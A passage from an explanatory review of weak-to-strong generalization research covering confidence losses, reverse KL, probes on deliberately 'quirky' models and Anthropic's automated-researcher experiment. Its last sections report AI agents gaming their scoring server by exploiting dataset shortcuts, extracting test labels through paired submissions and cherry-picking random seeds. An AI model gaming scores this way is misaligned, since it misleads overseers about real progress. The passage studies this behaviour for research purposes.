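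This is consistent with the earlier result that random errors average out, because the randomness here occurs during the supervisor's training rather than separately in each label. A supervisor trained on a small dataset picks up accidental patterns from it, and a different dataset would have given it different ones. After training, those patterns are fixed and affect every label the supervisor produces. For the student, the resulting errors are systematic, so more labels from the same supervisor make them easier to learn.

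A student with the right constraints can still filter out some of its supervisor's error. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) separates two parts of that error in linear regression. The student can suppress the scatter caused by the supervisor's limited training, but the error from task features that the supervisor cannot represent limits how much the student can learn from the labels.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, find a similar limit for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights. If the supervisor's penalty was too small, it fitted noise in its data, which a student with a suitable penalty can smooth out. If the supervisor's penalty was already at or above the best value, a student trained in the same way never does better. They show that a student can still do better if its penalty suits the task better,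 or if pretraining has already taught it a difficult part of the task that the supervisor can't learn.

These models leave out most of what happens in a large language model, so their exact thresholds may not carry over. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) comes closer to practice by studying image classifiers whose supervisors rely on a misleading clue. Photographs usually show cows in pasture and camels in desert, so a weak model may use the background to tell them apart. It will then tend to misclassify a camel standing in a field.

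According to their theory, the outcome depends on how common such atypical pictures are in the supervisor's training data and in the data the supervisor labels for the student. If the share is the same in both, the student always improves on its supervisor, given enough labels. If the shares differ, the student can fail to improve even with unlimited labels, and the gain tends to shrink as the difference grows.

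Liu and colleagues report that experiments on several image datasets support this. They also tested a remedy on ten pairs of models. After the usual training, they trained the student again on only the examples it was most confident about. This consistently improved accuracy when the shares were far apart, and it didn't require identifying the atypical pictures first. The practical difficulty for developers is that a supervisor may do well on its training data and then label a set in which the examples it handles poorly are much more common.

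### Mistakes that the student already shares

A student can also repeat its supervisor's mistakes because it tended to make the same ones before training. The supervisor's labels then match the student's own errors and cannot correct them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures this overlap with a score called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). Raw agreement would be misleading, because two very accurate models agree on most questions simply by both being right. CAPA therefore compares the agreement between two models with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

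CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose one model is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and another on 75%. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right on 52.5% and both wrong on 7.5%, so they would agree on 60%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. The full version uses the probabilities each model gives to the possible answers, and on multiple-choice questions it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

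The researchers paired each of four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of three students of 7 to 9 billion, making 12 pairs. They trained the students with the auxiliary confidence loss on all 15 language tasks. Students gained more on tasks where they had been less similar to their supervisor before training, with a correlation of −0.85.

Much of that correlation reflects differences in accuracy. A student gains more from a supervisor that is much more accurate than it is, and models that differ widely in accuracy also tend to be less similar. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically significant but means that similarity accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation in gains. The researchers also acknowledge that these are correlations. Showing that similarity itself reduces the gain would require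 making a model less similar to its supervisor without making it less capable, and nobody has a good way to do that.

The researchers also sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model had each answered correctly, which shows more directly what the students learned from their supervisors. Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the students were right 71.9% of the time. They repeated the supervisor's mistake the other 28.1% of the time, since the tasks have only two possible answers. Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the students were right 42.2% of the time. They had apparently learned some things from the supervisor that training on correct labels had not brought out. A smaller model can therefore contain knowledge that a larger one lacks, and the strong ceiling is not a strict upper limit.

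The researchers also looked at whether models become more alike as they improve. They divided 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On two broad collections of difficult questions, the more accurate groups had higher CAPA scores, meaning that their mistakes overlapped more than chance would explain. Harder questions accounted for little of the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

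The comparison was between models of similar ability available by early 2025, so it doesn't show that a small supervisor and a much larger student are becoming more alike. The finding matters more for a developer who uses one advanced model to label data for another. If the trend has continued, the two models are increasingly likely to be wrong about the same things, and their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

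### Whether a model that repeats mistakes still represents the truth

When a student model repeats its supervisor's wrong answer, its internal activations may still encode the right one. If so, copying damages the model's outputs more than its internal representations, and someone might be able to recover the right answer directly from the activations.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic mistakes on cue. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. The training label was correct if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a plausible but mistaken rule if it contained "Bob". For example, Bob's rule for addition accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high, and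 his rule for capitals treats a region's largest city as its capital.

Mallen and colleagues then trained linear probes on the activations for Alice's prompts only, and tested them on Bob's. This recreates the problem of telling the direct translator from the human simulator. On Alice's prompts, a probe that detects the true answer gives the same results as a probe that detects the answer the model is about to output. Their results differ only on Bob's prompts, where the model is about to output a false answer.

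Probes on the models' middle layers usually followed the truth. Mallen and colleagues scored them with AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the models' untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method then recovered 75% of the gap. It scored 0.79 on average, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. Averaged across probing methods, the share of the gap recovered was higher for more capable base models.

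The choice of layer mattered a good deal because probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output, including the mistakes it had copied. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as it did at the best layer. This rule doesn't require correct answers to Bob's questions.

They also trained a detector on the probes' outputs for Alice's easy questions and used it to flag unusual outputs. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Such a detector could flag a model's answer as unreliable even without providing the right one.

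The experiment is more favourable than weak-to-strong training because half of the quirky models' training rewarded them for giving the true answer. They therefore had to keep track of it alongside Bob's rule. A student trained only on a weak supervisor's labels never gets that reward, and may have less reason to compute the true answer on questions where the supervisor is wrong. The name was also an unusually clear cue, since a real supervisor's mistakes don't come with one attached. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all of the models' parameters instead of a small added set, the best method's recovery on the harder test fell from 76% to 69%.

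On the questions about capital cities and about who wrote which book, probes trained on Bob's answers found the truth about as well as probes trained on Alice's. Mallen and colleagues conclude that the models had difficulty learning Bob's wrong labels for these questions, and compare this to weak-to-strong generalization, where a student also fails to learn some of the mistakes in its training data.

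## The auxiliary confidence loss and attempts to repeat its results

Training on a wrong label pushes a student model away from the right answer, even if it was already giving that answer. Burns and colleagues tried to counter this with an auxiliary confidence loss, a term added to the training objective that reinforces the student's current answer. With it, their largest students recovered most of the performance gap on the language tasks. In later experiments with smaller models, the gains were smaller and less consistent.

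### How the loss works

On the language tasks, the supervisor's labels are probabilities. A label of 0.9 means that the supervisor puts the chance of "yes" at 90%. Plain fine-tuning minimizes the cross-entropy (CE) between the label and the student's prediction, a measure of mismatch that is lowest when the two are equal. The confidence loss divides the weight between this term and a second one:

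loss = (1 − a) × CE(weak label, student's prediction) + a × CE(student's hardened answer, student's prediction)

The hardened answer is the student's current prediction, rounded to 1 if it is above a threshold and to 0 otherwise. The weight a determines how much the student's own answer counts. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the two terms are equivalent to a single cross-entropy with a mixed target:

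target = (1 − a) × weak label + a × hardened answer

Suppose the correct answer is "no", or 0, the supervisor's label is 0.9 and the student's prediction is 0.3. The student's prediction is below the threshold of 0.5, so the hardened answer is 0.

- Without the added term, the target is 0.9. The student moves up, and once it passes 0.5 it repeats the supervisor's mistake.
- With a = 0.5, the target is 0.45. The student still moves up, but if it stops at the target it continues to answer "no".
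- With a = 0.75, the target is 0.225. The student moves down and becomes more confident in the right answer.

The rounding is essential. If the second term used the unrounded prediction of 0.3 as its target, the mixed target at a = 0.5 would be 0.6, and it would rise further as the student's prediction rose. The student would still end up at 0.9, but more slowly.

A student that answers "no" can keep that answer as long as (1 − a) times the weak label is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, this holds for every weak label below 1 when a = 0.5, but only for labels below about 0.67 when a = 0.25. At the lower value of a, the student can therefore keep its "no" when the supervisor's label is a low-confidence "yes", but not when it is a more confident one.

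Burns and colleagues increased a steadily from 0 over the first 20% of training, to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. This presumably gives the student time to learn what the task is before its own answers start to affect the target. In the example, a has to exceed 0.44 before the target drops below the threshold, which happens about 12% of the way through training if the maximum is 0.75 and about 18% if it is 0.5. Until then, training can still move the student to the wrong label. A real student can't fit each question's target separately, because all the questions change the same parameters. The arithmetic therefore shows only which way the loss pushes the student's answers.

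### The loss also protects wrong answers

The correct answer doesn't appear anywhere in the formula, so the loss protects the student's answer whether it is right or wrong.

| Situation | Correct answer | Weak label | Student's prediction | Target without the term | Target at a = 0.5 | Target at a = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student is right, supervisor is wrong | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
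| Student is wrong, supervisor is right | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| Student has already absorbed the supervisor's mistake | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.975 |

The confidence loss lets the student keep errors that plain fine-tuning would correct when the supervisor is right. If the student has already learned a mistake, perhaps early in training, its hardened answer is also wrong, and the loss reinforces the mistake more than plain fine-tuning would.

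The method therefore depends on the student being right in most of its disagreements with the supervisor. On yes-or-no questions, this means the student must be more accurate than the supervisor. The student in the earlier example corrected 125 of its supervisor's mistakes and got 75 other questions wrong. It was right in 125 of 200 disagreements, so its answers are worth protecting. A model only slightly larger than the supervisor might correct 60 mistakes and add 50. Protecting its answers gains little, and plain fine-tuning might have corrected some of the 50 new mistakes.

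Sometimes the supervisor is also meant to teach the student something it doesn't already do. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) tests this with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that outside researchers can fine-tune, but not with a custom loss. The researchers therefore replaced the confidence loss with training data that gave each question two answers, one from the weak teacher and one from the strong model itself. The student became more accurate than when it was trained on the weak answers alone, but it learned less of the style the teacher was supposed to pass on. Giving more weight to the student's existing behaviour weakens all of the supervisor's influence, including the part the developer wants.

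### Why the method needs balanced answers

A student could reduce the added term to zero by answering "yes" to every question with complete confidence. Burns and colleagues guarded against this by setting the threshold at the median of the student's predictions in each batch, the group of 32 examples that the model processes before each update. Half of the hardened answers are then 1 and half are 0. If the predictions in a batch range from 0.55 to 0.95, the student favours "yes" on every question, but the rule still rounds the lower half down to 0.

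This makes sense only because Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that each answer was right about half the time. Even then, a random batch of 32 often contains as few as 13 or as many as 19 questions whose answer is "yes". The rule would therefore round about two answers per batch the wrong way even for a perfect student. In batches of eight, the proportion of answers rounded the wrong way would be about twice as high. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025), which tested the loss with small batches, set a to only 0.2 to limit this instability.

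If the answers aren't balanced, the threshold has to reflect how common each answer is. Burns and colleagues suggest estimating these frequencies from the supervisor's predictions, but a supervisor that predicts "yes" too often would then distort the threshold as well as the labels. They consider the approach practical only for classification with few classes, because when there are many possible answers, as with chess moves or written replies, a batch contains too few examples of each to balance them.

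The balancing made little difference in most of their experiments but significantly improved results in a few. They also tried simpler terms that just reward predictions far from 0.5. These worked less well in fine-tuning and failed when the data was very unbalanced or when they left out the balancing step.

Another variant doesn't need a batch threshold and might work for generated text. It multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer, then rescales the products to add up to 1. In the example, the products are 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for "yes" and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for "no", so the target for "yes" is 0.79. The target is always closer to the supervisor's preferred answer than the student's prediction is, so the variant slows the student's movement toward that answer but never reverses it. In early tests on two language tasks, it improved on plain fine-tuning but did much worse than the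 main confidence loss.

### Results in the GPT-4 family

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. If the supervisor's accuracy were 70% and the ceiling were 90%, the student's accuracy would rise from 75% to almost 86%. On many datasets the students recovered nearly the whole gap, even with the smallest supervisors. The loss also generally did better than showing the student a few weakly labelled examples in its prompt.

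Students trained with the loss agreed with their supervisors significantly less often, and most of this drop came from questions the supervisors had got wrong. The gain was therefore largely due to students copying fewer mistakes, as Burns and colleagues had intended.

The loss also reduced overfitting to the weak labels. When the gap between the models was large, stopping training at the ideal step, rather than the step where the model best matched the weak labels, raised PGR by about 15 points with plain fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss. A developer who lacks correct labels, and so can't identify the ideal step, therefore loses less PGR with the confidence loss.

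Small students did slightly worse with the loss than without it, as expected, because their disagreements with the supervisor are less likely to be right. The loss also failed to help, or did harm, on some datasets where the gap between the models was small or where larger models did worse even with correct labels. Part of the largest students' advantage may also come from their higher maximum weight of 0.75. The published comparison across sizes doesn't separate the effect of this weight from the effect of size.

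The loss protects much less well when the supervisor's mistakes are easy to copy, and it almost failed when Burns and colleagues put the weak label in the prompt. If a student learns an error early in training, the loss then reinforces it.

### Repetitions with open models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment with openly available models. Qwen1.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, supervised Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion. The researchers started with 25 datasets, made up of the language datasets from Burns and colleagues and a few additions, and excluded four on which every model was almost perfect. They calculated PGR from AUROC, the ranking score described earlier, instead of accuracy. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 remaining datasets.

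The evidence for the confidence loss was much weaker. The loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. A paired t-test, which compares the average difference with its variation across datasets, gave p = 0.135. A Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences so that extreme ones count less, gave p = 0.079. Both tests were one-sided, which makes a positive effect easier to detect.

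If the loss made no difference, it would come out ahead on 16 or more of 21 datasets only about 1.3% of the time. The Wilcoxon result is less convincing than this count because the differences were relatively large on the five datasets where the loss did worse. The loss may therefore improve results slightly on most tasks and worsen them by more on a few.

EleutherAI points out that its models may be too small to show the effect. Its researchers estimated where their pair of models would fall in the results of Burns and colleagues, assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that pretraining computation grows with the square of model size. In that range, the confidence loss made little difference in the original experiment either, so EleutherAI's weak result doesn't contradict the original finding. By the same rule, EleutherAI's two open models differ by a factor of about 250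 in pretraining computation, compared with about ten million for OpenAI's smallest and largest models. These estimates are rough because models from different developers don't follow a common rule for how much data to train on.

EleutherAI also tried two other ways of relying more on the student. One was to train only on examples where the student was not yet confident. The other was to have the trained student relabel its training data and then train a fresh copy on the new labels, in two successive rounds. Neither consistently helped. The researchers suggest plain training may already have drawn out most of the knowledge a model of this size has about these tasks.

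*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) later compared methods on a larger student, Qwen-14B, supervised by either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B. It converted three datasets into yes-or-no questions: SciQ (science), BoolQ (questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (everyday reasoning). The table shows the PGR for plain fine-tuning, the confidence loss and reverse KL, an alternative discussed below.

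| Supervisor | Task | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 46% | 61% | 48% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 4% | −11% | 6% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 21% | 27% | 31% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 45% | 59% | 50% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 18% | 33% | 34% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21% | 21% | 31% |

The confidence loss helped in four of the six cases, made no real difference in one, and clearly hurt accuracy in one. The harmful case was BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, where the student trained with the loss scored 62.2%, below the supervisor's 64.9%. Plain fine-tuning had left the student only one point above its supervisor, so its disagreements with the supervisor were wrong almost as often as they were right. The student could do the task, since it reached 89.9% when trained on correct labels, but the loss can only preserve right answers that the student already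 gives.

*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* found that the confidence loss slightly improved the results of GPT-2 models trained to recognize the less harmful of two replies. None of these repetitions used a gap between weak and strong models close to the largest that Burns and colleagues tested, where they found the greatest benefit.

### Reverse KL and reverse cross-entropy

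Another approach is to replace the ordinary cross-entropy with a loss that puts less pressure on a student that confidently disagrees. Ordinary cross-entropy weights each answer by the supervisor's probability for it. The reverse version weights it by the student's. If w is the weak label and f is the student's prediction,

cross-entropy = −w log f − (1 − w) log(1 − f)

reverse cross-entropy = −f log w − (1 − f) log(1 − w)

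Reverse KL is the reverse cross-entropy minus the entropy of the student's prediction, a measure of the student's uncertainty. Like ordinary cross-entropy, it is lowest when the student's prediction f equals the supervisor's label w. Reverse cross-entropy is lowest when the student assigns probability 1 to the answer the supervisor rates most likely. So neither loss stops a student from copying a wrong label if it trains on that label for long enough.

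They differ in how strongly they push. The table gives the strength of the push towards "yes" when the weak label is 0.9, measured on the student's log-odds, which the model computes and then converts into a probability.

| Student's prediction | Cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

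Ordinary cross-entropy pushes a student hardest towards "yes" when the student is nearly certain of "no", whereas the reverse losses hardly push it at all. The same effect kept the planted errors in *ErrOPD* from spreading. However, the reverse losses give little or no protection to a student at 0.30, so they mainly protect answers the student is already sure of, whether right or wrong.

When there are several possible answers, reverse KL also tends to concentrate the student's probability on one to which the supervisor gives high probability, instead of spreading it over all of them. This behavior, called mode-seeking, is the main argument for reverse KL in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*.

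*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes a different argument, about hesitant supervisors. If a supervisor keeps the same preferences but expresses them with so little confidence that a label of 0.9 becomes 0.5004, a student that fits this label with ordinary cross-entropy predicts 0.5004 and learns almost nothing. With reverse cross-entropy, the best fit is still a confident "yes". In the paper's experiments, students trained with reverse cross-entropy remained accurate when the labels were this close to 0.5, while the accuracy of those trained with ordinary cross-entropy dropped rapidly.

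Xu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for encouraging confidence. They extend the result of Charikar and colleagues, that a student's gain is at least its disagreement with the supervisor, to cross-entropy and to students whose possible prediction rules don't form a convex set. In their version,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − reverse cross-entropy between the two models + entropy of the student's predictions + remainder

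Lower entropy means more confident predictions and a tighter bound, which is consistent with the purpose of the confidence loss. But the remainder partly depends on how far the student is from the truth, so a student can't improve just by becoming more confident in wrong answers. The remainder disappears if the student's predictions match a suitable average over the supervisors that could have trained it. Xu and colleagues prove that larger students approach this average in one simplified regression problem, but they don't prove it for cross-entropy.

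The experiments compared the losses on 12 combinations of supervisor, student and dataset, using GPT-2 and Qwen models. Six combinations used CAI-Harmless, a dataset about choosing the less harmful reply, and six used HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between replies. Reverse cross-entropy beat ordinary cross-entropy on all six HH-RLHF combinations but only one of the six CAI-Harmless combinations. The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on exactly the same seven combinations.

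CAI-Harmless was much easier than HH-RLHF. Students scored between 92% and 97% on the first and between 66% and 71% on the second. The pattern probably arose because most of the labels on CAI-Harmless were right, so resisting the supervisor was usually more likely to lower a student's accuracy than to raise it.

Xu and colleagues then combined the losses, using reverse cross-entropy for the labels the supervisor was least confident about and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. This beat ordinary cross-entropy alone in all 12 combinations, but the median gain was only about 0.2 percentage points. The largest gain was 3.2 points, for Qwen-14B supervised by Qwen-1.8B on HH-RLHF.

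In the comparison by Lang, Huang and Li, reverse KL was more dependable than the confidence loss. It improved on plain fine-tuning in all six cases, by 2 to 16 points of PGR, although the confidence loss gained more on SciQ. In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, the confidence term consistently worked better when combined with reverse cross-entropy than with ordinary cross-entropy.

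### Deciding which answers to trust

The confidence loss gives the student's answer the same weight on every question, however likely that answer is to be correct. Lang, Huang and Li instead trained the student to estimate the probability that it would answer each question correctly. Where the estimate was above 80%, they trained the student on its own answer. For the other questions, they used the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. This method had the highest PGR in all six of their comparisons. On BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, its PGR was 15%, compared with −11% for the confidence loss. However, the student needs correct labels from other datasets to learn to make these estimates.

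Another approach keeps the ordinary loss and discards unreliable labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether each of the supervisor's labels was correct, based on the supervisor's internal activations. They trained this network on a related dataset with correct labels, then trained the student only on the labels the network rated highest. On multiple-choice questions, the results were statistically indistinguishable from training on correct labels in five of eight pairings of supervisor and student, and better in one. The network became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. The study compared this method only with other ways of selecting labels, so it doesn't show whether filtering works better than the confidence loss.

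Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the student's accuracy before training, whereas PGR starts from the supervisor's accuracy. The choice of baseline matters a good deal with recent models. Qwen3-14B answered 79.4% of their multiple-choice questions correctly without training, and 87.0% after training on correct labels. Its supervisor scored 52.6%, so the untrained student would already have a PGR of 78%. The supervisor had no training on the task either, which makes the gap between the two unusually wide. Still, a high PGR can mostly reflect what a student knew before training, and the confidence loss may help partly by stopping weak labels from erasing that knowledge.

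## Automated researchers looking for better ways to learn from weak labels

People devised and tested the confidence loss and its alternatives. In April 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment in which AI agents did this kind of work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to raise performance gap recovered (PGR) as far as they could. The agents reached 0.97 on a task where two of the researchers had reached 0.23. The agents also exploited the scoring in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, so the 0.97 should be interpreted with some care.

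### The experiment

The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. Wen and colleagues chose models small enough that one training run took less than two hours. They set up three tasks, each with two possible answers: deciding which of two chat replies people preferred, whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and whether a program was correct. Each test included both new examples from the same source as the training data and examples from a different or harder source.

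The agents worked on the chat task, which resembles the reward modelling that Burns and colleagues found hardest. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on it: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, drawing out the student's own predictions without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. Their best result was the PGR of 0.23.

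Each agent then got its own workspace, the code for those methods, and a forum for sharing findings. It had no correct labels, but it could send its predictions for the test questions to a server as often as it liked and get back a PGR score. Each agent also got a different and deliberately vague research direction. One of these, which Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 454*, was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation. When Wen and colleagues left these directions out, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as training the student on its own predictions, and made less progress.

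The agents reached 0.97 within five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison with the researchers is uneven, because the researchers had only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started from the researchers' code.

### Estimating when the supervisor is wrong

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. The method that scored 0.97 is not among them. The one that deals most directly with copied mistakes is EM Posterior, which scored 0.78. It tries to work out which weak labels are wrong before the student trains on them. For a pair of chat replies, A and B, it works as follows:

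1. It shows the pair to the untrained student in several prompt wordings and in both orders, and records how strongly the student favours A or B each time. The average is the student's prior opinion, and the spread shows how stable that opinion is.
2. It estimates two rates for the supervisor: how often it would choose A if A were better, and how often it would choose A if B were better. These rates vary from pair to pair. They depend on the supervisor's confidence, the student's opinion and its stability, and whether the two models agree.
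3. It combines these rates with the student's prior opinion, using Bayes' rule, to get a new probability that A is better.
4. It trains the student on the new probabilities instead of the weak labels.
5. It uses the trained student's predictions to estimate the supervisor's error rates again, and relabels the data. The method goes through training and relabelling twice.

Suppose the student assigns a 30% probability to A being better, and the supervisor chose A. The new label depends on how reliable the supervisor is on pairs of this kind. The rates in the table are invented.

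| Supervisor on this kind of pair | Chooses A when A is better | Chooses A when B is better | New probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 90% | 20% | 66% |
| Barely informative | 60% | 50% | 34% |
| Usually wrong | 30% | 80% | 14% |

If the supervisor is fairly reliable, the new label follows its choice even when the student disagrees. If the supervisor's choice gives little information about which reply is better, the new label stays close to the student's own judgment. If the supervisor is usually wrong on similar pairs, its choice of reply A counts as evidence that reply B is better.

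EM Posterior could therefore correct systematic errors in principle, and unlike the confidence loss, it doesn't give the student's opinion the same weight everywhere. But the rates are hard to estimate without correct labels. The method looks for the rates that make the supervisor's actual choices most probable, allowing for either reply to be the better one. Apart from those choices, the only evidence about which reply is better is the student's opinion. If both models overrate long replies, the method can't detect the mistake from the data, and the student trains on it.

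### Discounting the disagreements

The method that scored 0.93 does much less work on disputed labels. It starts with CCS, which searches the student's internal activations for a signal that behaves like a preference: it should favour the same reply even when the two replies are shown in the opposite order. This search uses no labels, so it doesn't determine whether a high value means "better" or "worse". The method then chooses whichever meaning agrees with more of the weak labels.

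It then weights each training example. The weight is the higher of the signal's and the supervisor's confidences if they agree, and the lower confidence multiplied by a small number if they disagree. For example, if the signal is 80% confident, the supervisor is 90% confident, and the small number is 0.05, the example gets a weight of 0.9 if they agree and 0.04 if they don't, so agreement makes it count more than 20 times as much. The student makes one training pass over examples drawn according to these weights.

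EM Posterior estimates whether the student or the supervisor is right when they disagree about a pair, and keeps the pair with a new label. The CCS method instead gives the pair almost no weight. This protects the student from many of the supervisor's mistakes, but it also mostly discards cases where the supervisor could have corrected the student. Pairs that both models get wrong keep their full weight.

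The next stage uses no labels. The method makes small random changes to the student and moves it towards those that make its answers more confident and more consistent between the two orders. A student that always preferred the longer reply, with complete confidence, would get a perfect score on this measure, so the stage can only help if earlier training has already led the student to choose mostly right answers.

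Finally, the method combines the answers of 16 students trained with different random seeds, which determine random choices such as the order of the training examples. Combining models usually improves accuracy by itself, so part of the method's lead over EM Posterior may come from this step rather than from how it treats disagreements.

Another of the five methods, Overlap Density, achieved a PGR of 0.75 by keeping the half of the examples that best fit the student's internal representation of the text. It favours labels that are easy to predict from that representation and that similar examples share. This should remove scattered mistakes, but a method with a high PGR can still miss systematic ones. If the supervisor always overrates long replies, for example, those labels are also easy to predict, and the filter would tend to keep them. Wen and colleagues report PGR for each method but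 not how many of the supervisor's mistakes its students repeated, so we can't tell from their results which method reduced copying most.

### Transfer to other tasks and to Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the methods to mathematics and coding. They allowed changes to numerical settings, but not to the methods themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, gives the results:

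| Method | Chat rank | PGR on mathematics | PGR on coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | First | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | Second | 0.75 | Made results worse |

Even the 0.47 was about double the researchers' best coding result with existing methods. Wen and colleagues attribute the second method's failure to its heavy reliance on the student's predictions before any training, which were much less accurate on code than on mathematics.

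They also tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's own training infrastructure and a dataset of preferences about helpful replies. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which was within the noise. Both Anthropic and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describe this as a trial of the agents' best method. But the technical account identifies the method as EM Posterior, so the trial doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would perform on a production model.

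Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the student's prior opinions. They had asked the base model for a one-token answer, A or B, and its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. In the arithmetic above, if the student's prior opinion is 50% instead of 30%, a fairly reliable supervisor's choice of A produces a new label of 82%, and even a barely informative one produces 55%. The new labels then mostly repeat the supervisor's answers. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked the question badly. For example, they had not tried letting the model reason before it answered. But they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and datasets where the agents found them.

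### How the agents exploited the score

A server graded the agents' work with PGR scores, and the agents found ways to raise those scores without making the student better at learning from weak labels. This is separate from whether the student copies its supervisor, because the student never received a PGR score.

Some agents found shortcuts in the datasets. The mathematics data contained several proposed answers to each problem, and the most common answer was often correct. One agent skipped the supervisor and had the student choose that answer every time. In the coding data, agents worked out which programs came from the same language model, and which of these groups contained more correct programs. Wen and colleagues had tried to prevent shortcuts in this data by including equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty. Agents also wrote and ran tests for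 the programs, which gave them the answers without using the supervisor or the student.

Agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring server. An agent would submit its predictions twice, changing only one answer, and the submission with the higher PGR had the correct answer for that example. The agents did this for the five test examples they were least sure about.

The exploit that matters most for the 0.97 involved random seeds. Two students trained the same way but with different seeds will get slightly different test scores, partly by luck. In an extreme case, an agent trained students with many seeds, used the one with the best test score to train the next generation of students, and repeated this. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes choosing seeds this way as a search that improves the score but not the underlying quality.

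Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions prevented the exploits only if the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions and still used the same exploits. Anthropic says its researchers detected and disqualified entries that relied on tricks like the mathematics and coding shortcuts.

Other groups have also seen agents try to get lucky scores. *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post from the research organisation Arcadia Impact, describes an agent that decided its hidden test was mostly noise and then submitted more than ten near-identical solutions in a row. A commenter on the post had told Claude that its true goal was to do well on a separate, hidden set of images, but Claude's last 13 submissions still differed only in their random seeds.

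### How far to trust the 0.97

Choosing seeds probably accounts for only a small part of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the bias this introduces across a large collection of benchmark datasets. Reporting the best of 10 seeds raised AUC, a score from 0 to 1, by 0.016 on average, and the best of 100 by 0.026. If accuracy rose by the same amounts and the gap between supervisor and ceiling were 20 percentage points, PGR would rise by about 0.08 with 10 seeds and 0.13 with 100. A smaller gap would make the increase larger. The bias shrinks as the test set grows and practically disappears at 5,000 examples.

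That estimate is rough and covers only one choice among seeds. The agents also used the same test scores to choose among methods and settings, and some trained new students from the models that had scored highest by luck. Wen and colleagues concede that, with unlimited submissions, their test set was essentially a validation set, meaning data used to choose between versions. The highest score on such data tends to be inflated by luck.

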